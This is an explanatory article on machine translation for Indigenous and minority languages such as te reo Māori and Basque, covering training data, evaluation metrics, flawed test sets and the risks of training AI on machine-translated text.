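# Machine translation for Indigenous and minority languages, and the risks of training AI on its output

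## Languages with little text, and how translation systems learn them

Machine translation is the automatic translation of text or speech from one language into another. People speak roughly 7,000 languages, but for years the public translation services handled only about a hundred. In 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook, reached 200 with a system called No Language Left Behind (NLLB). *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna et al., 2026) describes its successor, which covers more than 1,600. Coverage does not guarantee a good translation, and most systems translate out of a small language much better than into it. Even so, developers who lack text in a small language increasingly use machine translation to produce it, then train other AI systems on that text.

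Most AI developers use text from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. About 90 percent of that text is in twenty languages, according to *BYOL*, a Microsoft paper by Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026). *BYOL* estimates that fewer than 100 languages have enough digital text to matter in training a modern language model. Two languages outside the top twenty are used as recurring examples here: te reo Māori, the Indigenous language of New Zealand, and Basque, which people speak on both sides of the western Pyrenees.

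### Learning from sentence pairs

A modern translation system is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it on parallel data, meaning sentences paired with their translations, instead of writing grammar rules into it. Software splits each sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each pair, the network takes in the source sentence and predicts the translation one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token.

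Take "The bird sang" and its Māori translation, *I waiata te manu*. Given the English sentence and the words *I waiata*, the network should assign a high probability to *te*. Where it does not, training shifts the weights slightly so that the probability rises. Over the whole collection of pairs, training minimises the sum of

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

where x is the source sentence and yₜ is the token at position t in the translation. The network has no other standard of good Māori than the Māori side of the pairs. A word that never occurs there is a word it has little chance of producing, and an error that occurs often there becomes, for the network, correct Māori.

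Without x, the formula is the training objective of a language model, which learns to predict running text. This first stage of training, called pretraining, needs no translations, and running text is far easier to find than sentence pairs. Pretraining gives a translation system fluency in a language such as English, Spanish or Chinese before it trains on any sentence pairs, and teaches it patterns that carry over between languages. Alastruey and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 3, Meta's openly available language model, on web text in over 2,000 languages, using at most 50,000 documents per language. They added Bible verses for about 1,600 languages and dictionary entries for about 1,000.

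Pretraining helps more with translation out of a small language than into it. A system translating Māori into English can use what it has learned about English to fill gaps in its interpretation of the Māori. When translating into Māori, it has to choose every particle and ending based on little Māori text, and translation quality for small languages is worst in this direction.

An experiment in the same paper suggests how much the quantity of pairs matters. Researchers further trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on professional translations into five African languages: Bambara, Mossi, Wolof, Yoruba and Ganda. They scored the results with chrF++, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards character sequences and words that a translation shares with a human one. When translating from English, the model scored 8.5 without the extra pairs, 18.7 with a collection of 225,000 tokens, 25.1 with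 another of 800,000, and 28.1 with three collections totaling 1.54 million. The largest gain came from adding the smallest collection, though the collections also differ in content, so the scores don't isolate the effect of quantity. NLLB, which had already trained on pairs in all five languages, scored 31.8 without the extra pairs, above Llama's best result, and 34.7 with the same 1.54 million tokens.

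### Five levels of resources

Translation researchers long divided languages into only two groups, high-resource and low-resource, and the NLLB team set the boundary at a million sentence pairs. Two groups are too few for 1,600 languages, so Alastruey and colleagues plotted translation quality in 1,560 languages, on a test drawn from the Bible, against the number of parallel documents in each, leaving out machine-made ones. (Most of these "documents" are single sentences.) Quality shifted clearly at about a million documents and again at about 40,000. They ended up dividing the languages into five levels.

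| Level | Parallel documents | Language varieties in the paper's test sets | Languages in its machine-translated training data (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | more than 50 million | 26 | 30 |
| Mid | 1 million to 50 million | 89 | 100 |
| Low | 40,000 to 1 million | 222 | 300 |
| Extremely low | 1,000 to 40,000 | 1,318 | 1,300 |
| Zero | fewer than 1,000 | 59 | 400 |

The test sets count each script or regional variety of a language separately, and thousands of languages have no test set. Even so, four in five of the varieties covered are in the bottom two levels.

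Most of the 1,318 languages are included because of the Bible. Translators have put at least part of it into more than 2,000 languages, many versions have permissive licences, and verse numbers stay the same across translations, so a program can easily line up any two versions. One Bible yields about 31,000 pairs. For example, the data in *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul--English* (2026), on a language of northeastern India, has one verse per row until row 31,095, where stories and conversation begin. Adding the 6,000 professionally translated sentences that the NLLB project commissioned for some small languages brings the total to only about 37,000. A language with more than 40,000 pairs therefore usually has a Bible and at least one other substantial source.

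The second source, Bible text, probably matters for more than its size, because its vocabulary and style are far from those of a news report or a text message. Alastruey and colleagues think Bible text may be acceptable for teaching a model to understand a language, but warn that a model generating such language would sound very unnatural and make various errors. The improvement at 40,000 sentences may come as much from adding a different kind of text as from adding a few thousand more sentences, and a plot of quality against quantity cannot separate the two effects.

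The levels also have exceptions. Some languages with fewer than 1,000 documents score as well as languages with far more, apparently because data from a large, closely similar language helps. A few with more than a million documents score badly. The team suspects poor or very narrow data, scripts that the tokenizer handles poorly, or text filed under the wrong language, as when a collection labels dialectal Arabic "Arabic".

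Money cannot quickly move a language from one level to the next, either. In many communities, older people speak the language best but know the national language rather than English, while younger people know English but speak the ancestral language less well. Agencies that worked only from English delivered worse translations at higher cost and left much of the commissioned work undone. The Omnilingual MT team found it easier to commission translations from French, Indonesian, Swahili or Spanish.

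### Te reo Māori and Basque

New Zealand's 2023 census counted 213,849 speakers of te reo Māori, the highest number ever, according to the *State of Te Reo Māori Report 2025* (2025) by Te Taura Whiri i te Reo Māori, the Māori Language Commission. That is about 4 percent of the population. Stats NZ's *People of Māori descent living in Aotearoa New Zealand*, from the same census, gives 978,246 people of Māori descent, so most of them do not speak the language. *Mapping Te Reo* (2025), by the New Zealand research consultancy BERL, finds that 18 percent of Māori report speaking it very well or fairly well. The Commission reports that young people are using the language more and that public use is growing, but that use at home and the share of Māori who speak it are declining. Te reo Māori has been an official language since 1987.

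The Basque Government's *Seventh Sociolinguistic Survey 2021* (2024) counted 809,341 people aged 16 or over who speak Basque well or quite well, up from 528,521 in 1991. They make up 30.2 percent of that age group across the Basque-speaking territory, but the share varies sharply by region.

| Region | Speakers aged 16 and over | Share of that age group | Legal status of Basque |
|---|---|---|---|
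| Basque Autonomous Community (Spain) | 681,072 | 36.2% | co-official with Spanish |
| Navarre (Spain) | 76,784 | 14.1% | co-official in the Basque-speaking zone |
| Northern Basque Country (France) | 51,484 | 20.1% | none |

Counts that include schoolchildren are higher. The Basque Government's *Significant data* reports 897,800 speakers aged five and over in the Autonomous Community and 92,500 in Navarre. Schools matter a great deal here because most new speakers learn Basque outside the home.

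*Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (Sainz, Perez and colleagues, 2025) reports that Basque ranks about 50th among the languages of Common Crawl, with roughly a thousandth as much text as English. The paper's Basque corpus still contains 4.3 million documents, or about 3.5 billion tokens, from news sites, Wikipedia and filtered web crawls. Zamir and colleagues place Māori in a tier of languages with between 5 million and 2 billion words of usable web text. *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, a University of Waikato report, lists the text its researchers could gather: Wikipedia articles, government PDFs, university theses, historic newspapers, a Bible and parliamentary debates. They also inspected the Māori portion of C4, a widely used web collection, and found that it was poor in quality and often not Māori.

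Māori words change little in form, and short particles carry much of the meaning. In *I kite au i te manu*, "I saw the bird", the first *i* marks the past and the second marks the object. Possession takes either *a* or *o*, so *te waiata a Hine* is a song Hine sings or composed, and *te waiata o Hine* is a song about her. English doesn't mark this distinction, so a system translating from English has to infer it. A macron, the bar that marks a long vowel, can also change the meaning, as in *tangata* (person) and *tāngata* (people). When the Waikato researchers trained a translation model with a tokenizer built from English-only text, the model dropped the *ā* and produced *tngata*. Some writers double the vowel instead of adding a macron, and others leave length unmarked, so *tēnā*, *teenaa* and *tena* can all be the same word. This leaves an already small collection of text with fewer examples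 of each spelling.

Basque uses endings where English uses separate words. *Etxe* ("house") becomes *etxean* ("in the house"), *etxera* ("to the house") and *etxetik* ("from the house"), and the plural has further sets of endings. The verb can mark the giver, the receiver and the thing given at once, so "I have given them to him or her" is *eman dizkiot*, while "you have given them to me" is *eman dizkidazu*. Each noun and verb therefore has many forms, most of them rare in any collection of text, and a translation system must produce correct forms that seldom or never appeared in its training data.

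Neither Basque nor Māori has a close relative with a lot of text that a translation system could learn from. Basque has no known relatives, and Māori's close relatives, such as Tahitian, Hawaiian and other Polynesian languages, also have little text.

### Indigenous, minority and low-resource

"Indigenous", "minority" and "low-resource" have different meanings, though people often use them interchangeably. "Indigenous" refers to peoples who descend from those who lived in a place before colonisation or before the present state, and who identify as Indigenous. "Minority" refers to a group's size relative to the rest of a country's population. "Low-resource" refers to how little text is available in a language, and in translation research it usually means fewer than a million sentence pairs.

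Māori is an Indigenous, minority and low-resource language. Basque is a minority language in Spain and France, though international bodies seldom count the Basques among Indigenous peoples. Guaraní is an Indigenous language, but most Paraguayans speak it, so it is not a minority language there. Chichewa is an everyday language for much of Malawi, where fewer than 4 percent of people speak English, but Zamir and colleagues still class it as low-resource. The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much text exists in it. Zamir and colleagues note that Icelandic has few speakers but a strong presence on the web, while Saraiki in Pakistan and Kituba in central Africa have millions of speakers and very little presence there.

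The meaning of "low-resource" varies with who uses it. *MLAIRE* (2026), a study of multilingual search, places Basque in its high-resource group beside French and Japanese, above Danish and Greek; Māori is in neither its high nor its middle group. The scheme behind that grouping counts labelled datasets as well as raw text, which may favour a language with active research centres. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, searched the titles and abstracts of 80,314 papers on language technology and found the label, or a similar one, applied to 1,073 languages, from some with a few hundred speakers to some with over a billion. They cite Basque as a case where the term means something fundamentally different from what it means for Wixárika, an Indigenous language of Mexico. For Basque, then, "low-resource" mainly means that English has vastly more text, while for Māori it means that a developer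 cannot find a few billion words of good text.

### How machine translation becomes training data

Faced with such a shortage, a developer can wait for people to write more or have a machine produce the missing text. Machine-made training text goes by the name of synthetic data, as opposed to native text, which people first wrote in the language itself. Machine translation enters the training of AI systems by four routes:

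- Developers machine-translate sentences to obtain extra pairs for translation systems, as Zamir and colleagues did for Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada, often by back-translation, in which the machine's text is only the input and the native text is the output to be learned.
- They machine-translate good English text and add it to what a language model reads in pretraining, as the same team did for Māori.
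- They machine-translate requests and answers for instruction tuning, the stage that turns a language model into a chat assistant, as Sainz and colleagues did for Basque because no public set of Basque instructions existed.
- Website owners publish machine-translated pages without labelling them, and the crawlers that gather training text collect those pages along with the ones people wrote.

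## How translation quality is measured, and where the measures fail

Developers who machine-translate text into Māori or Basque often cannot read the result, so they rely on a score to decide whether it is good enough to train on. The score can come from a program that compares the translation with a human one, a neural network that predicts how a speaker would rate it, or speakers who rate it themselves. All three methods become less reliable as languages get smaller, and the test sentences get worse too.

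### Counting shared words and characters

BLEU, which dates from 2002 and remains in wide use, compares a system's output with a reference, meaning a translation that a person wrote. For each length n from one to four words, the program computes the precision pₙ, the share of n-word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference. A sequence counts at most as often as it occurs there. Then

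BLEU = 100 · BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^¼, with BP = min(1, e^(1 − r/c))

where r is the number of words in the reference and c the number in the output. The factor BP lowers the score of an output shorter than the reference. Without it, a system could score well by writing only the few words it was sure of.

chrF applies the same idea to sequences of one to six characters, ignoring spaces. P is the precision averaged over the six lengths, and R is the recall, the share of the reference's sequences that the output contains, averaged in the same way. Then

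chrF = 100 · (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R), with β = 2

Setting β to 2 gives recall more weight than precision. chrF++ adds sequences of one and two words to both averages.

Suppose the right Basque word is *etxetik* ("from the house") and the system writes *etxera* ("to the house"). No word matches. But both words begin with *etxe*, so four of the output's six single characters match, along with three of its five pairs, two of its four triples and one of its three four-character sequences. P comes to 0.35, R to 0.29 and chrF to 30, for a word with the opposite meaning. Inside a sentence the error costs even less. Take as the reference *Mikel etxetik joan da*, "Mikel has left the house":

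| Output | Meaning | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mikel etxera joan da* | Mikel has gone to the house | 35 | 64 |
| *Mikel joan da etxetik* | Mikel has left the house | 38 | 65 |

The second output is correct, because Basque allows both word orders with a difference in emphasis, yet it scores almost the same as the wrong one. (Neither output shares a three-word or four-word sequence with the reference, which would make BLEU zero. The standard software avoids this by counting half a match for the first length with none and a quarter for the next.)

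Researchers often prefer chrF for languages like Basque because it gives credit for a correct stem with a wrong ending. But this can hide serious errors, because a Basque ending often carries a crucial part of the meaning, and in Māori a single letter separates a song by Hine from a song about her. *Evaluating Language Translation Models by Playing Telephone* (Saba and Skiena, 2025) describes the opposite fault in BLEU, which usually relies on one human reference and so penalizes correct translations that use different words.

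### Asking speakers

Human raters usually judge a translation's adequacy, meaning how much of the source's meaning it keeps, and its fluency, meaning how natural it sounds. For its 200 languages, *No Language Left Behind* (2022) used a protocol called XSTS, in which raters score each translation from 1 to 5 and give meaning far more weight than fluency. Because some raters are stricter than others, every rater also scored a shared set of translations into English, which the study used to adjust the other scores.

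Alastruey and colleagues extended the protocol to XSTS+R+P, which adds register (R), the level of formality that suits the situation, and paragraph context (P). Raters take points off a sentence that addresses an elder as if speaking to a friend, or that makes sense alone but clashes with the sentences around it. Each sentence receives the median of three raters' scores. The paragraph's score is the harmonic mean of its sentence scores, so a single bad sentence lowers it sharply. Sentences rated 5, 5 and 1 give 2.1, compared with an ordinary average of 3.7. The team compared protocols on 14 translation directions using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree fully and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. XSTS+R+P reached 0.80, against 0.57 for plain XSTS and 0.44 for a simplified protocol in which raters mark errors.

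Raters may agree so well partly because their task is narrow. When their comments strayed into style, the team reminded them to judge only whether the meaning matched. So a Māori sentence that keeps the meaning but that no speaker would write can get a high score. That may not matter much to someone who only wants to know what a notice says, but it matters more when the sentence becomes training data, because a model learns Māori from the text it trains on.

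Qualified raters are also hard to find. Alastruey and colleagues hired them through agencies and returned any batch in which ratings of the same sentence differed by two or more points in much over 3 percent of rows. Staff then spot-checked about a tenth of the items, using machine translation where they could, so for small languages the check on human raters depended partly on machine translation. The finished collection, Met-BOUQuET, has ratings for 119 language varieties, while the system covers more than 1,600 languages. The collection also leaves out the worst cases. In several directions involving languages with extremely little text, over 80 percent of the first batch received the lowest score, so the team cancelled the rest and left those directions out of the second round. Dropping them was a sensible use of the budget, but it makes average quality for small languages look better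 than it is.

### Metrics that learn from ratings

A learned metric is a neural network that predicts the score a person would give. COMET, one of the most popular, begins with an encoder, a pretrained network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. COMET then computes

score = f(enc(source), enc(output), enc(reference))

where f is a small network. As *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) explains, developers train COMET on ratings from past contests at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. A successor, xCOMET, also marks the words it counts as errors. Google's MetricX also learns from human ratings but starts from a different pretrained model, and it gives penalty points up to 25, so lower is better.

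Quality estimation needs no reference translation, so it can score any sentence pair, which is why developers use it to filter training data. In BLASER 3, the quality estimation model of Alastruey and colleagues, an encoder covering more than 1,600 languages produces one list of numbers for the source and one for the translation. A small network with 9 million weights predicts a rating from both lists and their differences and products. The team trained it on 1.6 million human-rated translations in 204 directions, then added 10 million examples scored by machine. For these, five systems translated 2 million sentences, and MetricX scored the results using references. BLASER 3 may therefore have picked up some of MetricX's mistakes.

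In a language absent from the training data, both the encoder and the scoring function f can fail. An encoder that has processed little text in the language turns its sentences into unreliable lists of numbers. XLM-R, the encoder behind COMET and xCOMET, was trained on 100 languages, including Basque but not Māori. xCOMET and MetricX learned from ratings in only a handful of translation directions, so f was not trained on the errors typical of other languages.

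### How closely metrics match speakers

Alastruey and colleagues compared eleven metrics with the human scores in Met-BOUQuET. For each of 144 translation directions, they computed Spearman's ρ, which is 1 if the metric and the raters rank the translations in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The table gives the average ρ for the best version of each metric. "Large" means a language with at least 50 million sentence pairs, and "smaller" covers all the rest.

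| Metric | Large to large | Smaller to large | Large to smaller | Smaller to smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| chrF++ | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| xCOMET | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| MetricX | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| BLASER 3 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

The learned metrics are clearly better when the target is a large language, but they lose most of that advantage when the target is a smaller one. Between two smaller languages, xCOMET does no better than counting shared characters. BLASER 3 leads in every group, but it was trained on other ratings from the same collection, often in the same directions, which gave it an advantage. In an earlier comparison in the same paper, its lead came from translation into English, where it reached 0.65 and MetricX reached 0.52. For translation out of English, which is mostly how developers produce training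 text in small languages, BLASER 3 reached 0.46 and MetricX 0.47.

Metrics regularly miss one catastrophic error, translation into the wrong language. To address this, Alastruey and colleagues multiplied each score by a language-identification program's confidence that the output was in the right language, which raised BLASER 3's average from 0.47 to 0.52. The adjustment depends on the program's accuracy, and closely related varieties remain a problem. Raters marked down translations from English that were in Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, but none of the metrics detected the error.

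Even between well-supported languages, automatic metrics tend to be lenient about a single wrong word. When "cucumber" in a Swedish sentence was translated into English as "tomato", the rating guidelines called for a 2 out of 5, but the automatic scores fell much less because nearly everything else was right. The metrics also favoured literal translation and ignored the rest of the paragraph. According to the paper, none of its metrics can adequately judge grammar, fluency or naturalness in the smallest languages.

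A metric's correlation with human scores is a fair way to compare it with another metric on the same translations, but a poor way to compare languages. Qian, Sindhujan and colleagues (2024), in *What do Large Language Models Need for Machine Translation Evaluation?*, measured COMET's correlation at 0.64 for Nepali to English and 0.36 for English to German. The gap is probably there because most of the German translations are good and therefore hard to rank, since COMET surely doesn't handle Nepali better than German. Saba and Skiena describe the same weakness among strong translations in general. Correlations can also be low when very few translations are good, as with French to Zarma, a language of Niger, and English to Plains Cree, which had some of the lowest correlations.

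Some recent results are more favourable to learned metrics. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), MetricX and COMET agreed with human rankings far better than BLEU and chrF++ did, although neither had been trained on ratings of Esperanto. BLEU was close to random for translation from Spanish into Esperanto. But XLM-R's training text includes Esperanto, and much of Esperanto's vocabulary comes from European languages, so the result is weak evidence of how the metrics would perform on a language like Māori. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) finds that metrics agree with native speakers no worse for Bengali (0.29) than for Thai (0.24) or Chinese (0.09). But all three figures are low, and Bengali has over 200 million speakers. For Swahili and Javanese, the paper reports only how well the metrics agree with each other, and that agreement could be high because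 they share the same faults.

*VakyArth* (2026), a study of four Indian languages, reports the most favourable figure, a correlation of ρ = 0.86 between COMET scores and human ratings. The figure comes from 416 translations with one rater per language, and it pools all four languages, which can raise a correlation if some are translated worse than others. COMET outperformed the newer xCOMET and MetricX, but the metrics still missed subtle errors in conveying what a speaker implied.

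Large language models can also judge translations. Qian and colleagues tested six open models, now several generations old, using general instructions. The models did better when given both the source and a reference, though some often failed to return a score. In the 2025 WMT contest for evaluation methods, large language models did well at ranking whole systems, but older metrics with a reference did better on single passages (Lavie, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). All the methods still had major difficulty performing reliably across many different languages.

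Any metric also becomes less useful once systems are optimised for it. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that their automatic ranking might favour systems that produce several candidate translations and pick one using quality estimation. They planned to replace it with a ranking based on human ratings.

### FLORES+, the Bible and BOUQuET

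These scores also depend on which sentences are tested. Three test sets cover most small languages, and Alastruey and colleagues count the varieties in each.

| Test set | First written in | Kinds of text | Varieties | Of these, with under 40,000 parallel documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES+ | English | news, children's textbooks, travel guides | 213 | 34 |
| Bible (Gospel of John) | Greek | scripture | 1,561 | 1,293 |
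| BOUQuET | eight languages other than English | fiction, dialogue, social media, how-to guides and others | 275 | 101 |

FLORES+ began as FLORES-101. *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (Goyal, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes how professionals translated 3,001 English sentences into 101 languages. Reviewers checked a sample of the translations into each language, which had to score at least 90 out of 100 to pass. FLORES+ now includes Māori and Basque.

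Native speakers who rechecked some of the other languages found much worse problems. Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages*, corrected the two public parts of the set, each about 1,000 sentences long. In Hausa, 63 percent of the sentences in the first part needed a correction, but only 7 percent in the second. In isiZulu the figures were 19 and 22 percent, and in Northern Sotho and Xitsonga they were between 6 and 8 percent. The American organisation Planned Parenthood had become "planned parents" in Hausa, and the isiZulu text contained a word-for-word translation of Whitehall, the London street. Many of the odd word choices in Hausa matched Google Translate's, and Abdulmumin and colleagues suspect that much of the Hausa text was machine-translated. If so, a system could raise its score by making the same mistakes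 as Google Translate.

Spelling errors in reference translations also distort scores. A linguist who checked more than half of the Yorùbá text for *Towards Afrocentric NLP for African Languages* (2022) found misspellings, several spellings of the same word and wrong tone marks. A system that writes the correct marks loses points when it is scored against a reference with errors like these. The same would happen in Māori wherever a reference left out a macron.

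Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Languages Still Left Behind*, asked one native speaker of each of four languages to check the first 50 sentences. The speakers judged 34 correct in Japanese, 27 in Asante Twi, 12 in South Azerbaijani and one in Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar. One Jinghpaw translation turned a police request that protesters step back onto the pavement because of traffic into an instruction to tidy the houses blocking the road. Jinghpaw scored 40 percent on the team's own quality scale, and even Japanese scored only 76. These scores are not strictly comparable with the 90 percent threshold because Goyal and colleagues did not publish its formula. The team could recruit only one rater per language, so it is unknown how far other speakers would have agreed.

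Some of the problems come from the English source sentences. The speakers did not know how to translate "pit stop" or a sporting "season", and Jinghpaw has no native word for spring because its region does not have four seasons. The sentences also contain many names. To test whether copying names alone raises scores, Taguchi and colleagues submitted "translations" that consisted of the names in each English sentence and a filler word repeated fifty times. The average BLEU was 0.29, compared with 10 to 14 for real systems on Jinghpaw. Copying names therefore probably inflates scores only a little, though the filler itself lowered the test score.

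In their other, more worrying experiment, they trained an NLLB model further on about 38,000 Jinghpaw sentences, mostly folktales and oral history, with English translations. Its BLEU from English into Jinghpaw fell from 11.0 to 2.3 on FLORES+, but rose from 4.2 to 12.2 on stories held back from training and from 17.0 to 24.4 on dialogues from a language textbook. The stories came from the same collection as the training text, which favours the retrained model, but the dialogues did not. Some of the fall on FLORES+ may reflect a real loss of quality, because a model trained on folktales may well get worse at translating news. Still, anyone choosing between the two models by FLORES+ alone would have picked the one that scored lower on the dialogues.

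For most of the languages with the least text, the Bible is the only one of the three sets available. Alastruey and colleagues reserved the Gospel of John for testing because the Gospels are the most widely translated books and John differs most from the other three. But about 30 percent of John's verses closely resemble verses elsewhere in the Bible, and a model may well have trained on John, since copies of the Bible are all over the web. A high score can therefore reflect memorization more than translation skill. The Bible's style is also so far from everyday writing that the score is a poor guide to how well a model translates other kinds of text.

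*BOUQuET* (Andrews, Artetxe and colleagues, 2025) was designed to avoid these problems. Linguists wrote its 1,750 sentences from scratch in seven languages, including Spanish, Indonesian and Hindi (later versions added Egyptian Arabic). The sentences form paragraphs, vary in formality and come with notes for translators. A Guaraní speaker can translate from the Spanish instead of the English. No model could have trained on the text before its release, but that protection weakens once a test set is public, and the team planned to hide part of it at first. However, agencies produced most of the translations, so those in the smallest languages may have the same kind of undetected errors as FLORES+.

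### When the test is a translation too

In every small language, all three sets consist of translations. When a system translates Māori into English on FLORES+, the Māori input is a translation from English, with English topics and probably some English sentence patterns. Text originally written in Māori is likely to be harder to translate, so the score overstates how well the system would handle it.

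The same bias can hide damage from machine-translated training data. When a model's training and test data are both translated from English, they share topics and translationese, the habits of wording that set translated text apart from native text.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, compared native and translated training data in Spanish, Russian and Chinese. They trained eight language models to follow instructions, using either requests and answers written by native speakers or the same number machine-translated from English. The models trained on native data did better in most cases on questions originally written in Russian or Chinese, but there was no clear difference on a machine-translated multiple-choice exam or on translated maths problems. A researcher who used only the translated tests would have concluded that translated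 training data was just as good.

A translated test can still show the gap between native and translated training data. On a reading test that professionals had translated from English and that required written answers, models trained on native data did clearly better. On open-ended questions, the result depended on which language model acted as judge. The gap also tended to widen as models improved, most clearly on tests that required written answers, which suggests that weak models make too many other mistakes for the effect to show.

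Chen and colleagues then translated the native Russian and Chinese data into English and back, which adds translation errors but keeps the original topics. Models trained on this data did better than models trained on ordinary translations from English. Missing local knowledge therefore seems to have done more harm than translation errors. But machine translation handles Russian and Chinese well, and its errors would probably matter more in Māori.

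## How good translation is now for Māori, Basque and other languages

Basque translation is now fairly good. In one small check this year, a system translating from English made no major mistranslations. For Māori, nobody seems to have published a test of the models released in 2026, and the most detailed comparison of commercial services dates from 2018. Translation is poor for most smaller languages, and it is usually much worse into them than out of them.

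### Basque

Basque speakers have several services to choose from. Google Translate covers the language, as do three local services: Elia, from the Elhuyar Foundation; Batua, from the research centre Vicomtech; and Itzuli, from the Basque Government. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) covers all four, but it tests for gender bias and not for overall quality. (Basque has no separate words for "he" and "she", so a system translating into Spanish or English has to guess.)

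The newest scores for overall quality are for systems that anyone can download. *Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages through Monolingual Data and LLM* (Luu, Soroa and colleagues, 2026) compares eight of them on translation from English into Basque. Two are different sizes of Latxa, a version of Llama that researchers at the University of the Basque Country trained further on Basque text. Another is the team's own model, a small Llama trained on whole Basque documents paired with machine-made English versions. The first test used single sentences from FLORES, and the second used 101 whole documents. People wrote the Basque text of these documents, and Llama produced the English, which people then corrected.

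| System | Sentences: BLEU | Sentences: chrF | Documents: BLEU | Documents: chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB (3.3 billion weights) | 14.2 | 51.2 | 2.5 | 22.8 |
| Dedicated English–Basque model | 19.6 | 58.1 | 1.5 | 20.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 5.3 | 41.5 | 9.6 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 12.6 | 52.9 | 20.0 | 62.2 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 10.8 | 50.3 | 20.2 | 63.1 |
| Latxa, 8 billion | 15.0 | 54.3 | 24.5 | 64.8 |
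| Latxa, 70 billion | 19.8 | 58.9 | 29.7 | 69.3 |
| The team's own model, 8 billion | 18.1 | 56.7 | 36.7 | 72.3 |

On single sentences, a conventional translation model trained only for this language pair did as well as the 70-billion-weight Latxa, which costs far more to run. Its scores fell sharply on whole documents, as did NLLB's. This is weak evidence about how well the two systems handle Basque, because such systems usually translate one sentence at a time and the team gave them whole documents with the paragraph breaks removed. In practice, users would split the text first. The document scores also favour the last three systems in the table, because the documents come from the corpus built for Latxa. Latxa may have trained on some of them, and the team's own model learned from other documents in the same corpus.

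The team also read several versions of 13 of the documents and counted the errors. The small Llama made 25 errors, of which 13 were major mistranslations. The large Llama made 12, mostly poor word choices, and two were major mistranslations. The team's own model made seven errors, none of them major mistranslations, though it left some English words untranslated. The sample is small, but the differences are large and match the scores.

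Luu and colleagues left out GPT, Gemini and Claude because they could not reproduce the results or check whether those models had trained on the test sentences. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and Gemma 3 from 2025, so the table lags well behind what a Basque speaker can use today. The team gives no scores for translation from Basque into English, but trusted the larger Llama to translate 213,056 Basque documents that way as training data.

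### Māori

In *Microsoft Translator Hub for Māori Language* (2018), Keegan and Cairns compared Google Translate with a system they had built using Microsoft's tools. They trained their system on about 300,000 sentence pairs from the Bible, software menus, reading material and conversation. Each system translated 2,500 sentences in each direction. On BLEU and five similar measures, all on a scale from 0 to 1, Google scored about 0.05 higher when translating into Māori and 0.01 higher when translating into English.

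Two Māori language specialists then rated 1,000 translations each, without knowing which system had produced each one. One clearly preferred Google's Māori and the other Microsoft's. The disagreement may come from the different sentences they rated, or from one specialist being stricter than the other. Both systems averaged a BLEU score of about 0.3, and only 15.6 percent of translations were highly accurate. Keegan and Cairns concluded that nobody could rely on output of that quality. In 2016, a candidate for mayor of Hamilton had embarrassed himself by relying on machine translation.

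Those figures describe systems of eight years ago, and there is little newer evidence. Microsoft's *AI strengthens te reo Māori use at NZ's largest digital news site* (2024) reports that the news publisher Stuff began a pilot in 2024 that machine-translated articles into Māori, with translators and editors checking each one before publication. *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (Pam, 2026) quotes an article in the magazine IEEE Spectrum reporting that ChatGPT answers questions fluently in the standardised Māori of schools and national television. But fluent Māori can still be a wrong translation, and the article gives no measurement.

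General models seem to be improving quickly at translating Fijian, a more distant relative of Māori. On the harder part of *M-GATE* (2026), a test from August, Claude Opus 4.5 had a normalised translation score of 0.38 for Fijian, and the newer Claude Fable 5 scored 0.62. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.52, and its newer GPT-5.5 scored 0.65. Māori has more text online than Fijian, so the best models have probably improved at Māori too, but this is a guess. Stronger models have come out since August.

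### Commercial services on pandemic texts

The most thorough recent test of commercial services covers neither Māori nor Basque, but it does show what such services do with languages that have little text. Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, used TICO-19, a collection of sentences about COVID-19 and related subjects that translators put into dozens of languages in 2020. The team tested 36 of the languages, in both directions with English. They ran Google Translate and Microsoft Translator in 2023, 2025 and 2026, and added GPT, Gemini and Claude models in 2026. These are some of the chrF++ scores from 2026:

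| Language | Into English: Google | Into English: GPT-5.4 | Into English: Claude Haiku 4.5 | From English: Google | From English: GPT-5.4 | From English: Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.7 | 74.9 | 73.6 | 74.2 | 75.1 | 72.8 |
| Swahili | 68.1 | 68.1 | 62.2 | 61.6 | 60.6 | 55.9 |
| Nepali | 74.4 | 72.9 | 69.8 | 56.2 | 49.2 | 50.3 |
| Amharic | 61.0 | 60.7 | 56.1 | 35.8 | 31.5 | 27.6 |

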